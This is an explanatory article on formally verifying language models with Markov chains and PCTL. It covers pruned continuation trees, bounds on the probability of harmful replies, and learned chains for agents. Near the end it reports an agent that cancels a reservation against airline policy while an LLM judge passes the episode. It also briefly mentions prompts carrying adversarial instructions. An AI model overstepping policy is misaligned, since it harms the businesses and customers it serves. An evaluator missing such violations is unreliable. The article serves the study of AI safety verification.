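# Formal verification of language models through Markov abstractions

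## Markov chains, temporal logic and text generation

Probabilistic model checking automatically calculates how likely a random system is to behave in a specified way. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with a probability on each move between them, and writes the requirement as a formula. A program called a model checker takes both and returns a yes or no, or a number. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, list wireless protocols, power management and models of biological processes among its uses. They consider exhaustive analysis its main advantage. The result covers every run the model allows, whereas a simulation covers only the runs that were sampled.

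Since 2025, researchers have applied the method to language models and to agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command or sending an email. Developers would like to support a claim such as "harmful text appears with probability below 1%" with a calculation, but today they often have only a batch of test replies. However, the calculation applies to a Markov chain that somebody built, either from the language model's own probabilities or from records of its behaviour. Showing that the result also holds for the language model is a separate and harder problem.

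### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands long. The text so far, including the prompt, is called the prefix. For any prefix, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. A decoding program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer prefix. It stops when it picks a special end-of-text token or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

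One setting, the temperature T, changes the distribution without changing the model. Softmax divides every score by T first:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

where z_v is the score of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Take two tokens with scores 2 and 0. At temperature 1 they get probabilities of 88% and 12%. At 0.5 the split is 98 to 2, and at 2 it is 73 to 27. As T approaches zero the top token takes everything, which is called greedy decoding.

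At any temperature above zero, every token has a nonzero probability unless the decoding program cuts off the unlikely ones. Without such a cutoff, a language model can produce any string, including harmful ones, so it is more useful to ask how probable a harmful string is than whether it is possible. A single greedy reply gives little information about that probability. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small tree of continuations in which the greedy reply is a safe refusal, but harmful continuations on the other branches have a total probability of 0.28.

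### Markov chains with labels

A Markov chain, here always in discrete time, consists of a set of states, a starting state, a table giving the probability of moving from each state to every state, and a labelling. Each row of the table sums to one. The labelling specifies which labels, such as "harmful" or "stove on", are true in each state, and formulas refer to states only through these labels.

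Such a system is a Markov chain because its next state depends only on the present one. Katoen (2011), in *Verifying Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, adds a second condition to the definition, that the probabilities stay the same over time, so a move is as likely at step 300 as at step 3. A state that ends the run gets a loop back to itself with probability 1.

This four-state chain, with invented numbers, models an agent that handles customer records. In s0 the agent is working normally. In s1 it has confidential records open (labeled "exposed"), in s2 it has sent them to an outsider ("harm"), and in s3 it has finished the job safely ("done").

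| From | to s0 (working) | to s1 (exposed) | to s2 (harm) | to s3 (done) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| s1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### PCTL, and one probability worked by hand

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is the usual language for stating requirements on such chains. A typical PCTL formula has an inner part that describes a run ("a harmful state comes up at some point") and an outer part, the P operator, that compares the total probability of such runs with a threshold. For example, P≤0.01 [ F harm ] is true in a state if the probability of ever reaching a harmful state from there is at most 0.01. Replacing the threshold with a question mark, as in P=? [ F harm ], makes the model checker return the probability itself.

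Four kinds of run description cover most uses. The manual page *The P operator* documents all four for PRISM, one of the main model checkers. The last column gives each example's value for the customer-records agent, starting in s0.

| Kind | In symbols | In words | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually | P=? [ F harm ] | the run reaches a harmful state at some point | 0.0125 |
| Always | P=? [ G ¬harm ] | every state of the run is free of harm | 0.9875 |
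| Until | P=? [ ¬exposed U done ] | the agent finishes, and has no confidential records open at any time before that | 0.75 |
| Step-bounded | P=? [ F≤5 harm ] | the run reaches a harmful state within five steps | 0.0094 |

The value for "eventually" is a reachability probability, the quantity at the centre of nearly all this work. To compute it, write x0, x1, x2 and x3 for the probability of ever reaching harm from each state. Two of them need no work. In s2 harm has already happened, so x2 = 1. From s3 the run goes nowhere else, so x3 = 0. For the other two, the probability of reaching harm is the average over the possible next states, weighted by the table:

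x0 = 0.6·x0 + 0.1·x1

x1 = 0.8·x0 + 0.04

The upper equation gives x0 = x1/4. Substituting that into the lower one gives x1 = 0.2·x1 + 0.04, so x1 = 0.05 and x0 = 0.0125. The requirement P≤0.01 [ F harm ] is false in s0 because x0 exceeds the 0.01 bound by a quarter of a percentage point.

"Always no harm" is the complement of "eventually harm", so its probability is 1 − 0.0125 = 0.9875. The until formula counts passing through s1 as failure, so y = 0.6·y + 0.3, which gives y = 0.75. The step-bounded value can be calculated without solving equations, by multiplying the probabilities along each path to harm and adding the results. The shortest path takes two steps and has probability 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. Staying in s0 for one step first adds another 0.0024. Continuing this way gives a total of 0.0094 within five steps and 0.0103 within six. The same agent therefore meets a 1% limit on five-step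 runs but exceeds it on six-step runs, so a verdict is hard to use unless it states the number of steps.

The verdict is just as sensitive to the probabilities in the table. If the chance of a leak from s1 were 0.03 instead of 0.04, with the difference going to s3, x0 would drop to 0.0094 and the unbounded requirement would hold rather than fail.

Model checkers do the same thing for large chains. As Kwiatkowska and Parker describe it, the program first finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1 by searching the graph of possible moves, then solves linear equations for the rest. When a PCTL formula contains other PCTL formulas, the program evaluates them starting with the innermost. Checking is fast if somebody can write the chain down. The running time grows linearly with the length of the formula and polynomially with the number of states, and Katoen charts timings for chains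 of up to a few million states on a laptop with one gigabyte of memory.

### Text generation as a chain over prefixes

Text generation fits the definition exactly if the state is the whole prefix. From the state "The exam was", the chain moves to "The exam was hard" with the probability the model gives to the token "hard". Kapoor and colleagues define the chain this way, as do Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. The Markov condition holds because the model computes its next-token distribution only from the prefix, which is the state.

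Any random process becomes a Markov chain if its state includes its entire history, so modeling text generation this way doesn't depend on any special property of language models. Here the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus all the text generated so far. Each step makes the prefix longer, so no state occurs twice in a run. The chain is therefore a tree, with the prompt at the root and finished replies at the leaves.

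The tree shape makes the arithmetic easier than in the four-state example. Spieker and colleagues point out that one pass from the leaves back to the root is enough. Each finished reply gets the value 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Each shorter prefix then gets the average of the values one token further on, weighted by the model's probabilities. The prompt's value, computed last, is the total probability of all the harmful replies. Kapoor and colleagues call this probability harmful reachability and take the labels from an evaluator, a separate program or model that judges each text harmful or safe.

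The number of prefixes makes the calculation infeasible. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) draw the complete chain for a vocabulary of three tokens and a reply of two. It has 13 states: the prompt, 3 one-token continuations and 9 two-token ones. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible replies of L tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens therefore gives 2.5 billion two-token replies and about 10⁹⁴ replies of twenty tokens, which is roughly one sentence. Faster computers help little, because each further token multiplies the total by 50,000.

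A real model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove that any such model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain, however long it generates. The states are all token sequences that fit in the window. Each step appends a token until the window is full. After that, each new token replaces the oldest one, so the chain can return to states it has visited before.

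A model with two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model on a string of 40 binary digits in which the sum of the previous three digits determined the next one. They then prompted it with every possible window and recorded the full 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they estimate that the table would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, so the chain is finite but far too large to compute.

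A sensible requirement on generated text needs either a step bound or a state that stands for the end of the reply. Zekri and colleagues show that their chain, once the window is full, settles into a single group of states that it never leaves. By a general theorem that Katoen states, a finite chain in such a group visits every state in it infinitely often with probability 1. So if even one full window in that group counts as harmful, "eventually harm" has probability 1 for every prompt and every model. This result is correct but useless, and it arises because the chain never stops generating, whereas real replies do stop.

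Changing the temperature also changes the chain, so a verification result obtained at one temperature applies only to the chain at that temperature. In the same toy experiment, the chain came close to its long-run behaviour after 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2, but had not done so after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

Part of an agent's prefix comes from outside the model, such as the contents of a web page, the output of a command or a user's answer. The model's next-token distribution gives no probabilities for these. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the underlying state to cover both the agent and its environment. When nobody knows how the environment will behave, Kwiatkowska and Parker use a more general model, the Markov decision process, which leaves some choices open. A probability bound must then hold for every way of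 making those choices.

### What people check instead

Since nobody can enumerate the full prefix chain of a real model, researchers build something smaller.

One option is a pruned continuation tree. It starts from a single prompt, keeps only the likely next tokens at each step, and sends the remaining probability to a sink, a state with no way out. The branch probabilities come directly from the model. Gross and colleagues built the first tool of this kind, LLMChecker, and to their knowledge no one had used PCTL model checking on a language model's text generation before. Each tree covers only one prompt, and the replies in their experiments were two to ten tokens long.

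The other option is a learned chain, in which each state covers many real situations instead of representing a text. An engineer chooses a few of these coarse states and estimates the transition probabilities by counting moves in traces, the recorded sequences of states or events from past runs. Wang and colleagues define their states through yes-or-no questions about the situation. In their example of a household agent, the probability of moving from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" to "stove on" is 31/184, or about 17%. Domain experts decide which states count as unsafe, and the model checker then computes the probability of avoiding them. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses five states, risk levels that run from "safe" to "violated", with probabilities estimated from 285 traces and 2,375 observed transitions. An agent in the "safe" state stays there on the next step with probability 0.54 and moves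 to "mild" with probability 0.32.

The learned chain has five states instead of 10⁹⁴, and it can describe runs too long for any tree of tokens to cover. But the Markov condition, which the prefix chain satisfies automatically, is only an assumption for the learned chain. Whether a household agent walks away from a lit stove may depend on an instruction it received twenty minutes earlier, which the state "stove on, agent in the kitchen" does not record. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which also fits a Markov chain to agent traces, acknowledges that the chain's outputs are meaningful only when the choice of states and the tests of fit support the approximation.

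It is also possible to do without a chain and estimate the probability of harm by sampling runs of the real system.

### From the chain to the model

Suppose a model checker reports that a chain reaches a harmful state with probability at most 0.01. An engineer who concludes from this that the deployed system causes harm in at most 1% of runs relies on four premises.

1. **Labels.** The labels capture the harm, so that the states marked "harmful" are the ones in which the feared event has actually happened.
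2. **Transfer.** The verdict on the abstract chain carries over to the real process that the chain stands for.
3. **Accuracy.** The probabilities in the chain are close enough to the true ones that correcting them would leave the verdict unchanged.
4. **Inputs.** The prompts or tasks behind the chain resemble those that the system meets in use.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, finds similar weak points in work on agents. The formal specification may not express what its author intended, and, independently, the verification may use an inaccurate model. For example, if the label "harm" in the customer-records chain covers emailing a file to outsiders but not sharing it through a public link, the total will omit leaks through such links even if the probabilities are accurate.

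Which premises need evidence depends on the chain. The full prefix chain would satisfy transfer and accuracy by construction, since its states are the model's actual prefixes and its transition probabilities are the model's own. The premises about labels and inputs would still need evidence, even if someone could enumerate all 10⁹⁴ replies. A pruned tree keeps the model's probabilities on the branches it retains, but the analyst must account for the probability that went to the sink. For a learned chain, all four premises need evidence.

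## Pruned continuation trees and the bounds they prove

A pruned continuation tree omits nearly all the replies a language model could give, and the model checker's result is exact only for the replies that remain. The tree sends the probability of all omitted replies to sinks, so their total probability is known. This total limits how far the result computed on the tree can be from the true value for the language model.

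### How LLMChecker builds a tree

LLMChecker takes a start string, a PCTL formula and a scoring program that turns any text into a whole number, such as a sentiment score from −100 to 100. The formula refers to that number, so "positive text" might mean a score of at least 30. The user also sets a probability threshold α, a maximum number of branches k and a length L. Gross and colleagues then build and check the tree as follows.

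1. Run the language model on the start string to get its next-token distribution.
2. Take tokens in order of probability, likeliest first, and stop when their sum reaches α or when there are k of them.
3. Add one state for each of these tokens, and give the move to it the model's own probability.
4. Send the remaining probability to a sink.
5. Repeat from every new state until the texts are L tokens longer than the start string.
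6. Score the text in each state, write the chain in PRISM's input language and give it to Storm, another model checker, together with the formula.

Suppose α is 0.8, k is 15 and the most likely next tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. The tool keeps the first three tokens, whose probabilities sum to 0.85, and sends the remaining 0.15 to the sink. Decoding programs usually rescale the kept probabilities to sum to one after a cutoff, but Gross and colleagues left them unchanged to stay close to the model's own mechanics. Every text in the tree therefore has the same probability there as in the model, and the bounds below rely on this.

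Pruning this aggressively makes sense only if a few tokens account for most of the probability. Gross and colleagues tested this on 153 user-written prompts. For the Gemma models, the three most likely tokens together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average. For Llama 2, it took more tokens to reach 90%.

They then checked six models at temperature 1, and the table gives some of the results. "Male-leaning" and "positive" refer to the scoring program's output, and "copied" means the five new tokens score above 90 for similarity to the novel's text.

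| Start string and event | Model | α, k, L | States | Encoding (s) | Building and checking (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because": male-leaning | Gemma-2B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 16,913 | 2,662 | 55 | 0.0020 |
| same | Llama-2-7b | 0.8, 15, 5 | 188,108 | 19,128 | 14,025 | 0.0003 |
| same | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 255,085 | 23,023 | 25,020 | 0.0365 |
| same | Genstruct-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 28,528 | 3,031 | 258 | 0.0224 |
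| "Lolita, light of my life,": copied | Gemma-2B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,843 | 92 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| same | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,823 | 138 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| "The exam was": positive | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | 185 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| same | Llama-2-7b | 0.9, 5, 4 | 690 | 119 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| "Our story": always easy to read | Gemma-2B | 0.6, 3, 10 | 3,906 | 59 | 0.4 | 0.0158 |
| same | Llama-2-7b | 0.6, 3, 10 | 20,953 | 1,781 | 91 | 0.0000 |

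Encoding five tokens of Mistral-7B took about six and a half hours, and building and checking the chain in Storm took almost seven hours more. BERT and Gemma-7B produced no useful text for the "player" prompt. Their trees had 11 and 94 states, and both gave a result of zero.

Gross and colleagues conclude from these numbers that the four models in the upper rows lean male, since female-leaning text scored lower for each one (0.0030 for Mistral-7B), and that Gemma-7B copies *Lolita* more closely than Gemma-2B does. Whether these conclusions hold for the full models depends on the continuations that were pruned into the sinks.

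### An interval for the true probability

Spieker and colleagues prove the theorem that connects a tree to its model. Let D be the probability that the tree gives to some event, and let S be the diverted mass, meaning the total probability that ends up in sinks. The model's true probability P then satisfies

D ≤ P ≤ D + S

The proof divides the possible replies to the prompt into those that stay inside the tree to their end and those that leave it at exactly one step. Replies that stay have the same probability in the tree as in the model, because pruning does not rescale the probabilities it keeps, so those that fit the event contribute exactly D. Replies that leave have total probability S, and the tree doesn't show how they end. The event's probability P therefore lies between D, if none of them fits the event, and D + S, if all of them do.

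In this example with invented numbers, someone asks a chatbot whether to mix bleach with ammonia, a combination that gives off a poisonous gas. Replies are two words long, each word counts as one token, and α is 0.8.

| First word | Second word | Probability of the reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (0.50) | "never" (0.70) | 0.350 | safe |
| "No" | "stop" (0.15) | 0.075 | safe |
| "No" | all other words (0.15) | 0.075 | sink |
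| "It" (0.32) | "depends" (0.60) | 0.192 | safe |
| "It" | "helps" (0.25) | 0.080 | harmful |
| "It" | all other words (0.15) | 0.048 | sink |
| all other words (0.18) | any | 0.180 | sink |

The tree's value for harm is 0.080 and the diverted mass is 0.075 + 0.048 + 0.180 = 0.303, so the true probability of a harmful reply lies between 0.080 and 0.383. The model therefore violates a requirement of "at most 0.05" and meets one of "at most 0.40", but the tree cannot settle "at most 0.10". Suppose the first word "Yes" accounts for 0.10 of the 0.18 in the last row, and nine tenths of its continuations encourage the user. Then the discarded branches would add 0.09 to the probability of harm, more than the 0.080 the tree found.

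Spieker and colleagues use a different pruning rule from LLMChecker's. They keep every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, drop a path once its total probability falls below one in 10,000, and stop at 20 tokens. Discarded branches, texts that hit the length limit and texts that break the required output format go to separate sinks. When the event requires a well-formed output, the upper bound can exclude the format sink, because adding tokens cannot repair a text that has already broken the format.

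### LLMChecker's results as intervals

If every step keeps at least a fraction α of the probability mass, the tree keeps at least α^L after L steps. Kapoor and colleagues, who use the same pruning rule to compute bounded harm reachability, state this bound and the condition that the cap k must never stop the selection before the selected probabilities sum to at least α.

| α | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 |
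|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

For the "player" prompt, with α = 0.8 and L = 5, up to 67% of the probability may be in sinks. The true value for Llama-2-7b, listed as 0.0003, could therefore be anywhere from 0.0003 to about 0.67. The bounds prove that Mistral-7B produces male-leaning text within five tokens at least 3.65% of the time, but not that it leans male, because the probability of female-leaning text could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.68.

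The copyright result is better supported. Gemma-7B continues the novel nearly word for word at least 33% of the time, which is a substantial finding by itself. But the bounds don't support the comparison between the two Gemma models, because with α = 0.9 the interval for Gemma-7B (0.33 to 0.74) overlaps the one for Gemma-2B (0.06 to 0.47). The readability runs prove the least, since keeping 60% of the probability mass per step for ten steps guarantees only 0.6% of it. The difference between 0.0158 and zero is no basis for ranking Gemma-2B above Llama-2-7b.

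All of these intervals assume that the cap k never binds, but one of the paper's comparisons makes that doubtful. With α = 0.9 and two tokens of Gemma-2B, a cap of 32,000 gave a tree of 9,637 states and a result of 0.005, while a cap of nine gave 499 states and 0.004. Since α was the same, the smaller cap must have cut off tokens at some prefixes before their total probability reached 0.9. Gemma may need only three tokens on average, but some prefixes have much flatter distributions. Where the cap binds, α no longer guarantees a minimum for the probability mass the tree keeps. For example, if the cap were 15 and the tokens it kept had a total probability of 0.4 at each of five steps, the tree would keep about 1% of the mass.

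These are worst cases, and the real diverted mass may be much smaller, because the last token kept usually takes the sum well past α. The sink is a state in the finished chain, so the query P=? [ F sink ] returns the diverted mass exactly. Spieker and colleagues report this value, which makes their results easier to interpret than those of Gross and colleagues, who do not.

### Why a zero proves less than a positive value

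The tree's value is always a lower bound on the event's probability. This is cautious when the event is desirable, such as "the agent finishes the job correctly", because the model does at least as well as the bound. When the event is harmful, the bound can understate the danger. A positive value proves that harmful replies are at least that likely, but a value of zero proves only that their probability is no greater than the diverted mass. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their guarantee.

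An engineer who needs an upper bound on the probability of harm can therefore use D + S. Equivalently, the engineer can write the formula for the desirable event and subtract the tree's value for it from 1. In the bleach example, the tree's value for "the reply is safe" is 0.350 + 0.075 + 0.192 = 0.617, so the probability of harm is at most 1 − 0.617 = 0.383, the same upper bound as before.

A very small positive value can also prove very little, since without a cutoff every harmful string has a nonzero probability. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the fact that any part of the tree, however chosen, gives a valid lower bound. Their program uses the model's internal activations to pick out branches that look likely to turn harmful and explores those first. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens per prompt, it found nonzero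 lower bounds between roughly 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁶ on three models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. These bounds are sound, but they are too small to show whether a model meets a developer's limit of 1%.

One-sided bounds work much better when the event is among the model's most likely outputs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model reproduces a passage from its training data with small changes. At each step, the search keeps only the 20 or so most likely partial texts. For a passage of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 7B, it proved a lower bound of about 0.01, or 89% of the estimate from 10,000 sampled continuations, with about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. The search finds memorised passages because they are on the most likely branches, but it more often discards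 harmful replies from a model trained to refuse.

### A manufacturing planner with perfect test accuracy

Spieker and colleagues applied their method to another research group's small model, which plans how to manufacture a part. The input has six features, such as geometry, tolerance and batch size, and the output is a sequence of operations, such as milling and then grinding. The model follows the GPT-2 design, with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens. There are only 7,840 possible parts, so the test set can cover a large share of them.

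Its developers had released eight versions, trained on 1% to 70% of the parts. Spieker and colleagues built one tree for each test part under each version, 37,554 in all, and ran 262,878 checks on a laptop without a solver failure. In the table, accuracy is the share of test parts for which the greedy output matches the reference plan. Success mass is the average probability of finishing a well-formed plan in the tree.

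| Share of parts used in training | Accuracy | Average states | Success mass | Low-probability sink | Ordering coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 55 | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.252 |
| 15% | 100% | 16 | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0.576 |
| 20% | 100% | 16 | 0.922 | 0.079 | 0.705 |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 0.949 | 0.051 | 0.971 |
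| 50% | 100% | 16 | 0.968 | 0.032 | 1.000 |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 1.000 |

Five versions have perfect accuracy, but their success mass ranges from 0.907 to 0.974. The 15% version puts about 9% of its probability on outputs that greedy decoding never selects but sampling sometimes produces. Test accuracy does not reflect this because it depends only on the greedy output.

In manufacturing practice, a plan should begin with exactly one operation that gives the part its shape, continue with any number of cutting steps and end with any finishing steps. The last column, ordering coverage, is the share of test parts for which the tree gives a probability of at least 0.90 that the plan follows this order. Since each tree's value is a lower bound, the true share is at least as high as the one reported. Spieker and colleagues set a coverage of 0.90 as the threshold for deployment, and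 the version trained on 30% of the parts is the first to meet it.

However, this column measures how concentrated the model is more than how well it orders operations. From the 10% version upward, no tree contains a misordered plan, so a part misses the 0.90 mark only when more than 10% of its probability went to sinks. The 15% version fails on 42% of parts for this reason alone, though its true coverage could be 100%. The zero for misordered plans, in contrast, may overstate how well the model orders operations, because misordering could still have an average probability of up to 0.155 in the 10% version and up to 0.026 in the 70% version.

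Finer pruning still left some probability in the sink. On 200 parts with the 70% version, lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.1% raised the success mass only from 0.9746 to 0.9747, and a threshold of 0.01% raised it to 0.981. About 1.9% stayed in the sink even when the program also followed paths down to a probability of one in a million. Spieker and colleagues attribute this remainder to many valid alternative plans, each too unlikely to keep. That may be right, but it can't be confirmed from the tree, which does not contain those plans.

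Temperature affects coverage through the same mechanism. For the 30% and 70% versions, coverage stayed at 0.97 or above up to temperature 1 and dropped sharply at 1.3, where the flatter distribution pushes more tokens below the threshold. Spieker and colleagues call temperatures up to 1 the certified safe range. This is the range in which they have a proof of safety, and the drop at 1.3 doesn't show that the model starts to misorder plans there.

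The trees also predict the results when a factory draws several plans and keeps one that passes the ordering check. If one draw succeeds with probability p, at least one of N draws succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the weakest version, trained on 1% of the parts, ten draws at temperature 0.5 almost always included a correctly ordered plan. They included the reference plan for 56% of parts, compared with 47% for greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the rates for ten draws fell to 52% for a correctly ordered plan and 20% for the reference plan.

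When a tree contains a violation, the program can find the most probable violating path for an engineer to inspect. This is a shortest-path problem if each move with probability p is given a length of −log p. In the 1% version, the most probable misordered plan has a probability of 0.0035 and starts with grinding, a finishing step, before any operation has shaped the part. The model could have a more probable violation that is missing from the tree, since a path through a single discarded token could have a probability of up to 0.005.

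### Molecules that are complete but impossible

The second experiment used an 87-million-parameter GPT-2 model that generates molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of characters. The model's vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens, some 50 times as many as the planner's. Spieker and colleagues gave it 200 short starting strings, such as a single carbon atom. They labeled the finished strings with RDKit, a chemistry program that rejects structures no real molecule could have, such as those in which an atom has too many bonds.

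The larger vocabulary made the trees much larger. They averaged 13,150 states, with a maximum of 37,397. Building one took 485 seconds on average and checking it took 43, whereas each planner tree took less than a second.

A complete string often wasn't a valid molecule. For 90 of the 200 beginnings, the tree contained at least one valid molecule. Among these, complete strings had an average probability of 0.248 and valid molecules 0.084, so about two thirds of the probability of complete strings belonged to invalid ones. Another 94 beginnings led only to complete strings that RDKit rejected, and the remaining 16 led to no complete string. The planner had no such gap between complete and valid outputs, because its output format ruled out most malformed plans.

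The trees do not prove Spieker and colleagues' claim that the model never produces a valid molecule from 110 of the 200 beginnings. Even for the other 90, which were more successful, complete strings account for only a quarter of the probability, and the rest goes to sinks. Strings cut off at the 20-token limit have an average probability of 0.018 over all 200 beginnings, so they average at most 0.04 over these 90. More than 0.7 must therefore go to the sinks for unlikely or malformed strings. The finding that two thirds of completed molecules are impossible describes the model's most likely outputs, and the share among all its outputs could be quite different.

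### Narrowing the interval

Exploring more of the tree can narrow a wide interval, and it makes sense to start where pruning removed the most probability. Spieker and colleagues adapt counterexample-guided abstraction refinement to do this. In each round, the program ranks the discarded branches by the probability of reaching the branching point times the probability of the discarded token. It then expands the top few, adds them to the tree and runs the model checker again. It stops when the probability of reaching the low-probability sink falls below a target or when it reaches the limit on rounds.

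In the bleach example, the first branch to expand would be "Yes", with a probability of 0.10. Its harmful continuations have a total probability of 0.09, so the lower bound on harm rises from 0.08 to 0.17 while the upper bound stays at 0.383. If those continuations were safe, the lower bound would stay at 0.08 and the upper bound would drop to 0.293, narrowing the interval by the same 0.09.

Refinement helped the planner only moderately. Spieker and colleagues ran five rounds on 50 parts per version, expanding five branches each time. The median probability in the low-probability sink fell from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30% version and from 0.027 to 0.021 for the 70% version. For the 1% version, where the interval was widest, it fell from 0.929 to 0.919. No version came near the target of 0.001.

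A program can also build the whole tree in this order from the start. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always extends the unfinished text with the highest probability and updates both bounds after every step. In its toy example, a model translates a request to list files into a shell command, and any command containing a dangerous instruction counts as a violation. After eight runs of the model, safe commands have a total probability of 0.58, violations 0.09 and unfinished texts 0.33, so the probability of a safe command lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The program discards very unlikely tokens to save memory but counts their probability as unresolved, which keeps both bounds sound.

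Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this order needs the fewest model runs to resolve every text whose probability exceeds some tolerance ε. A text is never likelier than its own beginning, so a program that works downward from the likeliest text reaches all the necessary prefixes before it runs the model on an unnecessary one. LLMChecker's rule, by contrast, applies the same α and k below a prefix with a probability of 0.001 as below one with a probability of 0.5.

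The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task with adversarial instructions attached. A prompt counted as safe if the model's reply had at least a 90% probability of meeting the requirement, and as risky otherwise. One task was to complete a piece of code in at most 32 tokens without a known security flaw. For Llama-3.3-70B, the program proved 155 of these prompts risky and 25 safe, and left 120 undecided. Across the five models, 40% to 54% of the code prompts stayed undecided, and each took about two minutes. Replies consisting of a single email address were far easier, with at most 52 of 300 prompts undecided after 15 to 26 runs of the model.

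Greater precision quickly becomes expensive. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance in tenfold steps:

| Tolerance ε | Model runs per prompt | Average width of the interval | Undecided prompts (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

Each step takes about five times as many runs and narrows the interval by a little under 40%. If this pattern continued, an interval of width 0.01 would take on the order of a hundred million runs per prompt. Checking a requirement such as "harm in at most 1% of replies" takes at least that precision.

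The figures above apply to the model's full distribution at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, with a cutoff that keeps at most 20 tokens and 80% of the probability at each step, the average width fell to 0.011 and only 9 prompts stayed undecided. This cutoff is part of the system under test. The deployed decoding program discards the tokens outside the cutoff and rescales the rest, so no probability is left over for a sink. A developer who deploys fixed decoding settings can therefore get much tighter bounds.

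### Longer replies

Spieker and colleagues stopped at 20 tokens and Wadhwa and colleagues at 32, but a typical chatbot answer is hundreds of tokens long. To guarantee that at most 1% of the probability is lost, a pruned tree must keep 99.95% of it at each step over 20 tokens, and 99.995% over 200.

Chat models make this easier than the size of their vocabulary suggests. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a model's branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant cuts this number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply sometimes from 12 to 1.2. It usually falls further as the reply goes on. But even a branching factor of 1.2 gives about 38 typical replies of 20 tokens and about 80 million of 100 tokens.

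Safe behaviour can be hard to prove because there are so many ways to phrase it. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and bounded the answer that followed each piece of reasoning. The program could prove the answer safe in only one of the 301 cases where Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's reasoning included a decision to refuse a request for toxic text. The model had spread its probability over many differently worded refusals, each too unlikely for the program to resolve.

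## Errors in harm labels and in the choice of prompts

A pruned tree gives bounds on the probability of a label. If the program that assigns the label "harmful" is wrong about a reply, the model checker adds that reply's probability to the wrong total, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. The tree also starts from a single prompt, so its bounds do not apply to other prompts.

### Checkable and judged labels

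A program can assign some labels exactly, such as whether a reply contains a particular account number or whether an agent called the function that deletes a file. The readability score in Gross and colleagues' experiments is also exact, since it depends only on sentence length and syllable counts. Such a label can still miss the harm an engineer has in mind, but everyone who runs the check gets the same answer. Deciding whether a reply is harmful usually takes judgment, and researchers mostly leave it to an LLM judge, a language model that reads a text and returns a verdict.

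*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) compared the two kinds of label on 2,160 customer-service episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent canceled it even though the airline's policy forbade it. The conversation ended politely, and the LLM judge passed it. A simple rule caught the error by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

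When the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of episodes. Of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark marked as failures, the judge passed 929.

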